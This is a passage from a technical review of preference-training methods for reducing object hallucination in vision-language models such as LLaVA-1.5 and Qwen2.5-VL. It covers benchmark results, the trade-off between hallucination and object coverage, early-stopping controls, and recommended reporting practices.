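| | HalluVL-DPO | 83.3% | 80.4% | 63.4% | 75.3% |
| | HalluVL-DPO, weighted | 84.8% | 82.8% | 75.0% | 69.6% |

The models rejected many more false premises after training, but their accuracy on true ones fell to between 70% and 76%. LLaVA's average accuracy across the true and false premises in CP-Bench rose from 50% to 73%. If training had only made it more inclined to reject premises, this average would have stayed at 50%, so it became better at telling true premises from false ones. But it still gets about a quarter of reasonable questions wrong, which would irritate users.

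HalluScope somewhat favours HalluVL-DPO, because GPT-5 mini wrote the false-premise questions for both the benchmark and the training data, but the gains on CP-Bench show that the effect isn't limited to those questions. Antidote did almost as well on HalluScope's false premises, though its advantage over the untrained model depended heavily on the training settings. It rejected 39.9% of them with the original settings and 81.8% with settings that Khayatan and colleagues found by search. Leaving Antidote untuned would therefore have made HalluVL-DPO look about twice as good as Antidote on these questions.

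Removing one type of pair from the training data mainly lowered scores on tests with the same type of question. Only the pairs with wrong attributes helped on every benchmark. Developers who want to correct a particular kind of error should probably include pairs with that error in the training data. Khayatan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 but didn't train them, so their results don't show whether training on such pairs reduces hallucination in 2025 models.

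### Models that reason before answering

Some newer models write out a chain of reasoning before the final answer. *Seeing Through the Chain* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that this can make hallucination worse. Two reasoning models derived from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, R1-Onevision and MM-Eureka, did worse on AMBER than Qwen2.5-VL-7B itself. They also attended less to the image and more to the text. The answer usually contained a hallucination when the reasoning did, and almost never otherwise. This could be partly because a difficult image makes mistakes more likely in both.

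The C3PO method deletes the least informative 10% of the words in each reasoning chain, fine-tunes the model on the shortened chains, and then applies DPO. The chosen example contains reasoning corrected by Qwen3-VL, followed by the reference answer. The three rejected examples are the model's original output, its output when the image is partly masked, and its output when told to trust its general expectations over the image.

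Fang and colleagues also adapted RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO to the same five models. The figures are CHAIRs on 300 COCO images.

| Model | No extra training | RLAIF-V | OPA-DPO | C3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 36.7% | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.0% |
| Orsta-R1 | 40.7% | 39.7% | 41.7% | 35.3% |
| MM-Eureka | 44.0% | 41.3% | 41.3% | 40.0% |
| MM-R1 | 37.0% | 38.7% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| ThinkLite | 41.7% | 40.3% | 40.0% | 38.0% |

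RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO, which had worked well on LLaVA-1.5, barely changed the average hallucination rate and made some models worse. C3PO lowered the rate on all five models, but only by a relative 8% or so on average. Its largest gain, on Orsta-R1, was 16 answers out of 300. The improvement is consistent enough to be believable, but much smaller than the LLaVA-1.5 results would suggest.

It is also unclear how much of C3PO's success comes from correcting the reasoning. On Orsta-R1, removing the loss that applies only to the reasoning raised CHAIRs from 35.3% to 37.3%. Removing the ordinary DPO loss, which covers the reasoning and answer together, raised it to 39.7%, close to the model's starting score.

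C3PO may reduce hallucinations about more than objects. On a GPT-4-judged test that includes positions, relations and attributes, Orsta-R1's share of hallucinated sentences fell by 14%. Accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions, which cover existence, attributes and relations, rose by 0.4 to 1.7 points across the five models. Neither result separates relation errors from the others.

### Spatial relations and text in images

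*Reducing Hallucination in Vision-Language Models via Stage-wise Preference Optimization under Distribution Shift* (Xu, 2026) targets these errors most directly. It uses a much larger model, built on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-3. The model first undergoes supervised training on basic tasks such as recognising objects and reading text, then DPO on 50,000 to 120,000 harder pairs about spatial relations, partly readable text and false premises. The rejected answers are slightly altered versions of the good ones, so both are detailed and plausible.

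Three model judges compared the trained model's answers to about 839 image questions with the answers it gave before training. GPT-4o preferred the trained model in 276 cases and the earlier one in 207, and judged most of the rest equal. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the trained model by 316 to 256, and a Llama 4 model by 317 to 265. All three leads are larger than chance would normally produce.

These verdicts show which answer a judge prefers, not how often either model hallucinates. Xu gave longer answers more weight in the training data and added detail to them, and the judges may have rewarded the extra detail. The questions cover indoor and outdoor scenes, food, landscapes and plants, with no separate score for spatial relations or text.

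The evidence on those errors consists of selected examples. When asked how many pages a book has, or what food costs when no price is visible, the earlier model guessed and the trained one said that the image didn't show it. These examples show that the trained model can respond this way, but measuring how often it does would require a fixed set of questions about each kind of error. Where other researchers have taken such measurements, the results are not encouraging. Deng and colleagues' edited images gave lower accuracy on relation questions than generated images did, and in Zou and colleagues' tests both DPO and OPPO made a model worse at reading text.

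## Side effects on coverage and other abilities

In November 2026, Lee compared four preference-trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B: RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO, CSR and HA-DPO. All four hallucinated less than the base model but also named fewer of the objects in the image, so Lee measured how much of the reduction in hallucination the base model could match just by saying less.

### Fewer objects in captions that stay long

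The CHAIR figures below come from 500 COCO photographs, which every model described in response to the same request.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Coverage on CHAIR | Words per caption | Object F1 | AMBER Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no preference training | 80.5% | 90 | 76.9 | 51.8% |
| RLAIF-V | 68.4% | 93 | 78.7 | 50.0% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 65.1% | 78 | 76.5 | 46.6% |
| CSR | 66.0% | 75 | 75.7 | 45.1% |
| HA-DPO | 76.2% | 84 | 77.3 | 49.8% |

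Coverage on CHAIR fell by 4 to 15 points, but caption word counts fell by no more than about a sixth for any model. Checking only caption length would have missed most of the change.

Object F1 combines coverage $R$ with precision $P$, the share of the objects a caption names that are really in the image (counting each object once):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The base model has a precision of 73.6% and a coverage of 80.5%, with a harmonic mean of 76.9. RLAIF-V has 92.6% and 68.4%, with a harmonic mean of 78.7. This 1.8-point gain is the largest of the four but just misses statistical significance (95% interval −0.01 to 4.0). On a second set of 500 COCO photographs, the changes ranged from −2.0 to +1.2 points, and only CSR's 2.0-point loss was significant.

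F1 weights precision and coverage equally, but a reader who minds invented objects more than missing ones would still prefer RLAIF-V's captions.

### Stopping the base model early

Lee's main test makes the base model name as few real objects as the trained model, then compares their hallucination rates. This avoids having to weigh coverage against hallucination.

A language model finishes an answer by producing a special end token. Lee added a constant $b$ to that token's score at every step. With greedy decoding, the caption then ends at the first step $t$ where

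$$\log p_t(\text{end}) + b \;\geq\; \max_{w \neq \text{end}} \log p_t(w)$$

Suppose that after two sentences about the kitchen photograph, the base model gives the end token a probability of 5% and the most probable next word 60%. Their logarithms differ by $\log 12$, or about 2.5, so any constant $b$ of 2.5 or more ends the caption there. The text before that point doesn't change, so one ordinary caption per image is enough to work out the result for every positive $b$.

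A larger constant gives shorter captions, lower coverage and fewer hallucinations, but it doesn't make the model better at recognising objects. Lee chose the constant on half of the images, compared the models on the other half, and repeated this over several random splits.

For RLAIF-V, the calculation goes as follows. The base model's CHAIRi is 14.39% and RLAIF-V's is 3.39%, a raw gain of 10.99 points before rounding. When the base model stops early enough to match RLAIF-V's coverage of 68.4%, its CHAIRi is already down to about 7.6%. RLAIF-V is still 4.25 points better. The share of the gain that stopping reproduces is

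$$1 - \frac{4.25}{10.99} = 61\%$$

| Model | Raw CHAIRi gain, points | Gain left at equal coverage | Reproduced by stopping | Reproduced at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 10.99 | 4.25 | 61% | 0% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 10.49 | 2.39 | 77% | 14% |
| CSR | 8.90 | 1.28 | 86% | 22% |

On the second set of photographs, the shares were 58%, 61% and 74%, so the range over both sets is 58% to 86%. HA-DPO's raw gain of 2.32 points was too small to give a reliable share, and no clear advantage remained at equal coverage.

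The last column gives the results when the base model's captions are instead shortened to match the trained models' captions in length. This control reproduces little of the gain because the trained models' captions are still long. RLAIF-V's are longer than the base model's, so there is nothing to cut. At equal coverage, the four trained models' captions had 1.3 to 1.8 times as many words as the shortened base captions.

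The share of each method's gain explained by early stopping varied more on AMBER. It was 64% for CHAIR-DPO and 103% for CSR, which left CSR with no advantage. It was only 20% for RLAIF-V, which lost less than two points of coverage there.

### What the remaining gain shows

RLAIF-V's remaining 4.25-point advantage is evidence that it does more than leave things out. CHAIRi could exaggerate this advantage, though, because the trained models' longer captions repeat real objects more often. Such repetition doesn't affect the share of captions with any false object. At equal coverage, that share was 14.8% for RLAIF-V and 22.4% for the shortened base captions, a difference of 38 captions. CHAIR-DPO also did better than the base, at 14.0% against 18.6%, but CSR did slightly worse, at 21.0% against 20.0%.

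Lee also tested whether the image determines which objects the trained models avoid. Lee fed each model the base model's captions word by word and recorded the probability it assigned to each object's name. Compared with the base model, RLAIF-V lowered the log-probability of real objects by 2.70 and of hallucinated ones by 6.92, a gap of about 4.2. With a different photograph in the prompt, the gap shrank to 0.85, so most of RLAIF-V's ability to distinguish real from hallucinated objects depends on the image. The lower probability of real objects also helps to explain the lost coverage.

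For CHAIR-DPO and CSR, the gaps were only 0.52 and 0.32, and they were no smaller with the wrong photograph. The test therefore provides no evidence that any advantage these two models keep at equal coverage comes from better use of the image.

These results cover only objects, for one base model, one prompt and greedy decoding. The share measures how much of the gain early stopping can reproduce, and Lee does not claim that preference training works by making a model stop early. Early stopping may not be the best way to trade coverage for accuracy. When Lee asked the base model for a brief description, CHAIRi fell to 11.46% with coverage at 79.0%. Early stopping gave 13.15% at the same coverage, though the difference on these photographs could be due to chance.

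### Making the trained models write more

Lee tested whether the trained models miss objects only because they stop too soon, by subtracting up to 10 from the end token's score to make them continue. On CHAIR, RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR recovered only 2%, 9% and 4% of their lost coverage, excluding settings where 5% or more of the captions reached the length limit. On AMBER, they recovered between 8% and 24%.

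The extra text was mostly repetition. CHAIR-DPO's captions grew from 78 words to 117, but the number of different objects in them rose only from 2.06 to 2.13. Across the three models, 94% to 96% of the added object mentions were of objects already in the caption. In one case, RLAIF-V's caption already included a cake, a person and a tie, and the added text described a bride and groom enjoying their cake.

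Early stopping reproduces much of the gain while late stopping recovers little of the loss, largely because of the order in which the base model mentions objects. The trained models dropped 3% to 7% of the real objects in the first third of the base model's list, but 36% to 51% of those in the last third, where hallucinations are also more common. Early stopping cuts the text before these late objects appear, while the trained models use the same space to say more about objects they have already named.

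### Fewer yes answers on POPE

RLAIF-V was also 3.4 to 5.6 points less accurate than the base model on POPE's yes-or-no questions, depending on how the absent objects were chosen. When they were chosen at random, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 82.8%, and the share of questions answered yes fell from 40.6% to 33.5%.

Lee then shifted the base model's preference for "yes" over "no" by a constant, until it answered "yes" as often as each trained model. This reproduced the accuracy of all four trained models to within 0.8 points on every set of questions. RLAIF-V therefore scored lower mainly because it answered "no" more readily. By this measure, the training neither improved nor damaged the model's ability to tell present objects from absent ones.

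### Restoring the missed objects

The base model's caption of the same photograph names nearly half of the real objects that RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR miss. Lee used the base model's captions to restore these objects without further training. If only the base model names an object, and it assigned that name a probability above a threshold, the method adds a sentence to the trained model's caption saying that the object is also in the image.

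The three models reached 79.2% to 79.7% coverage on the second set of photographs, using thresholds fixed on the first set, against 80.1% for the base model. But their share of false objects, counting each object once, rose from 8.4% to 21.6% for RLAIF-V, from 7.6% to 25.0% for CHAIR-DPO and from 12.2% to 25.8% for CSR. This removed most of the benefit of preference training, since the base model's share was 26.9%.

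Only 41% to 45% of the added objects were in the images. For one photograph, restoration correctly added a truck that RLAIF-V had missed, but it also added a car and a fire hydrant that the base model had hallucinated.

A stricter threshold gives a better trade-off between coverage and hallucination. When Lee aimed to restore about half of the lost coverage, RLAIF-V named 72.3% of the objects, and 12.1% of those it named were false, compared with 17.5% for the base model stopped early at the same coverage. Restoration needs a second caption from the base model for every image, and the added sentences follow a fixed template, so it is more useful as evidence that the base model still recognises many of the missing objects than as a finished solution.

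### Training data that goes beyond what the model can make out

The connection between stopping and hallucination predates Lee's study. Sun and colleagues had warned that overly detailed reference answers teach a model to guess, and *Less is More* (Yue, Zhang and Jin, 2024) linked this to the decision to stop. In ordinary instruction training, each word of a reference answer after the first also teaches the model not to stop yet, even if the model has already described everything it recognises.

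The first experiments tested whether LLaVA-1.5's decision to end a description depends on the image. Adding noise to the image made the model more likely to stop. Joining a second image to the first, or hiding the first 30 tokens of the description, made it less likely to stop. The model seems to compare what it has written with what it can recognise.

Their training method protects this tendency. Where the reference answer continues with token $y$, they leave the end token out of the probability calculation:

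$$p_y = \frac{\exp(z_y)}{\sum_{j \neq \text{end}} \exp(z_j)}$$

Here $z_j$ is the model's score for token $j$. Training can still make $y$ more probable than other words, but no longer lowers the probability of stopping. Where the reference answer ends, training is unchanged.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Words | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original model | 100.6 | 50.0% | 15.4% | 77.1% |
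| trained on detailed descriptions | 79.7 | 40.2% | 12.3% | 75.7% |
| trained on all of LLaVA's instruction data | 76.2 | 36.8% | 11.3% | 74.3% |

Yue and colleagues consider the small loss of coverage worthwhile. Cutting the original captions short, or favouring the end token during decoding, either reduced hallucination less or lost more coverage. A model that learns when to stop can do better than Lee's early-stopping control, which applies the same constant to every image.

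The choice of instruction data also affects hallucination and coverage. Yue and colleagues scored each item by how much it would discourage the model from stopping, then removed the 20% with the strongest effect before training an older LLaVA model. CHAIRs fell from 35.4% to 27.0%, but coverage also fell, from 64.8% to 58.9%. Removing a random 20% made no difference to CHAIRs. When they removed the 20% that discouraged stopping least, captions grew from 58 words to 101 and CHAIRs rose to 46.6%. Preference training could also discourage stopping if its loss includes a term for imitating detailed reference answers.

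### The same trade-off in decoding methods

Methods that change how a model selects words, without training it, often make its output less detailed too. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues tested six of these methods on three 7-billion-parameter models in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (September 2026). They did not test preference training, so their results show only that detail can also be lost without it.

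On LLaVA-NeXT, methods with lower hallucination rates tended to have lower coverage, with a correlation of 0.73 on CHAIR and 0.70 on AMBER. Both figures are imprecise because they come from only six methods. CAAC and CEI reduced hallucination on CHAIR without losing coverage, but no method improved both. VCD and M3ID, which amplify the influence of the image, made the model mention more objects, both real and hallucinated. Lee also applied VCD to RLAIF-V, which raised CHAIRi from 3.39% to 5.06% with almost no change in coverage.

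Fazli and colleagues then ran MMStar, whose questions a model shouldn't be able to answer without the image. Of 18 results for fine-grained perception, only two improved by more than a point, and most got worse. Results in the other categories were mixed. On LLaVA-1.5, for example, a method called AGLA gained 6.4 points in mathematics and lost 10.4 in science and technology. Each of MMStar's six categories has only about 250 questions, so some of this variation is probably chance, but there was no sign of a general improvement.

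Changing the model's attention had a similar effect in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026). For one kitchen scene, the altered model no longer mentioned an oven that wasn't there and still named the refrigerator and the sink, but its caption was shorter and less fluent.

### Coverage on a newer model

Coverage does not always fall. HALVA and BPO both raised LLaVA-1.5's coverage on AMBER while reducing hallucination, and OPPO raised it by nine points. For newer models, *Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful comparison. It trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with several losses, using the model's own answers, labelled by a larger model, for the preference methods.

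They report a caption score, which is the harmonic mean of coverage and the share of named objects that are actually in the image. The COCO column uses their own list of 160 object types, twice as many as COCO's.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Caption score, AMBER | Caption score, COCO | AMBER, accuracy on yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| no extra training | 76.5 | 64.2 | 83.9% |
| DPO | 77.7 | 70.0 | 71.8% |
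| mDPO | 76.3 | 66.5 | 82.9% |
| SymMPO | 75.5 | 65.4 | 85.4% |
| OPA-DPO | 67.8 | 53.9 | 85.4% |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 51.4 | 83.8% |
| SCAPO | 82.8 | 78.7 | 87.4% |

Plain DPO improved both caption scores, whereas the four LLaVA models had no significant gain in F1. But plain DPO's accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell by 12 points, perhaps only because it changed how often it answered yes, as RLAIF-V did on POPE. OPA-DPO did badly on descriptions, consistent with the drop in coverage it had caused in LLaVA-1.5.

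The last two rows are reinforcement learning methods, which score new answers during training instead of learning from fixed pairs. GRPO compares several answers to the same question and gives every word in an answer the same reward or penalty. In the kitchen example, mentioning a jar of honey that isn't there lowers the score of the whole answer, including the words about the woman, the bread and the cup. The model can avoid the penalty by saying less. Long and colleagues used an open-ended count of facts and found that detailed descriptions fell from 41.6 to 31.7 after GRPO.

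SCAPO, their own method, splits the answer into short clauses and rewards each one separately. A clause scores 1 if it names a real object for the first time and names nothing false. It scores −1 if it names any false object, −0.1 if it names no object on the list, and 0 if it only repeats real objects. The clause that mentions the honey therefore scores −1, while the clause about the cup keeps its reward.

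On AMBER, SCAPO raised coverage from 64.0% to 73.2%, but the share of false objects fell only slightly, from 4.9% to 4.8%. Nearly all of the improvement in the caption score therefore came from naming more real objects. On MMHal-Bench, the share of answers with a hallucination fell more, from 39.6% to 33.3%.

A complete list of objects was important for coverage. For 5,000 training images, the team recorded whether each of the 160 kinds of object was present or absent. When they used COCO's labels instead, AMBER coverage reached only 66.1%, presumably because the model received no reward for mentioning real objects outside COCO's 80 kinds.

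Training accounts for less of SCAPO's yes-or-no result than it appears to in the table. The model first writes a description, then answers with that description in its prompt. The untrained model improved from 83.9% to 86.9% when it used the same procedure, and SCAPO added only another half a point.

DPO has a similar weakness because it also judges each answer as a whole. Lee suggests testing two changes: pairing answers with similar coverage, and rewarding the model for objects that a checker has confirmed. SCAPO's results favour the second change, though SCAPO uses a different kind of training.

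### General image tests

Effects on broader abilities vary a good deal. EMPO lowered MME's perception score by 7%, and the BPO model lost eight points on SEED-Bench. Lee found no significant change on MMStar for any of the four models. For RLAIF-V, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 2.7, so a large drop is unlikely. SCAPO barely changed Qwen2.5-VL's general scores. MM-Vet went from 65.9 to 66.0, MMMU (university-level questions) stayed at 53.8, and all seven measures changed by less than 2% in relative terms.

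Qiu and colleagues expect a larger $\beta$ in DPO to protect these abilities by keeping the model closer to the reference model. In their own results on BPO's pairs, however, SEED-Bench accuracy was three points lower with $\beta = 0.3$ than with $\beta = 0.1$, though the two runs may differ in other ways.

Steady general scores are reassuring, but they also show that reducing hallucination seldom makes a model more capable overall. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Oriented Preference Alignment for Enhancing Multi-Modal Comprehension Capability of MLLMs*, attribute this to most preference methods targeting hallucination and, they argue, overlooking what a model needs for wider comprehension. Silkie's results fit this view, since pairs chosen for overall quality improved its broad abilities and pairs of human corrections didn't.

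### Recovering language ability

Preference training can also repair damage from an earlier stage. Learning to answer questions about images can make a language model worse at text conversation. On MT-Bench, a text-only test that GPT-4 grades out of 10, LLaVA-1.5-13B scores 5.99. Vicuna, the language model inside it, scores 6.57, and even the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna scores 6.17. Li, Lin and Pei (2024), in *Multi-modal Preference Alignment Remedies Degradation of Visual Instruction Tuning on Language Models*, attribute the drop to visual question sets, which are less varied and less complex than the text instructions used to train Vicuna.

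About 5,000 questions came from two existing instruction datasets, one about scientific graphs and the other designed to reduce hallucination. LLaVA wrote four answers to each question, and Gemini rated them from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The answer with the highest total became the chosen answer, and the rejected answer had to score at least two points less.

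After DPO on these pairs, LLaVA's MT-Bench score was 6.73, slightly above Vicuna's. The recovery is surprising because every training question came with an image. Scores rose by 4.9% on MM-Vet and 6% on LLaVA-Bench, but the LLaVA-Bench gain is less convincing because the researchers had used that benchmark to choose their training settings. They report little loss on tests of visual knowledge.

Fine-tuning LLaVA directly on Gemini's answers to the same kind of questions lowered its scores on both text and image tests. Training LLaVA on ratings of its own answers was evidently safer.

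Part of the MT-Bench gain could come from style. The team used Gemini for the ratings so that LLaVA wouldn't learn GPT-4's preferences before GPT-4 judged it, but model judges may share some preferences, and training on their labels can increase habits such as hedging. Later evidence on text-only ability is thin. The seven general scores for SCAPO and the MMStar results all involve images, so they don't show whether preference training against hallucination preserves or restores text-only conversational ability in newer models.

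### What to report beside a hallucination rate

Some of these experiments already report more than hallucination. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, for example, lists coverage on COCO and several general tests in the same table. A useful report would include:

- coverage, and the number of different objects named per answer;
- hallucination at equal coverage, with the base model stopped early for comparison;
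- answer length, and the false-object rate with each object counted once;
- the share of yes answers beside any yes-or-no accuracy;
- a general image test, a test of reading text in images and a text-only conversation test;
- the base model's own scores from the same run, with confidence intervals.
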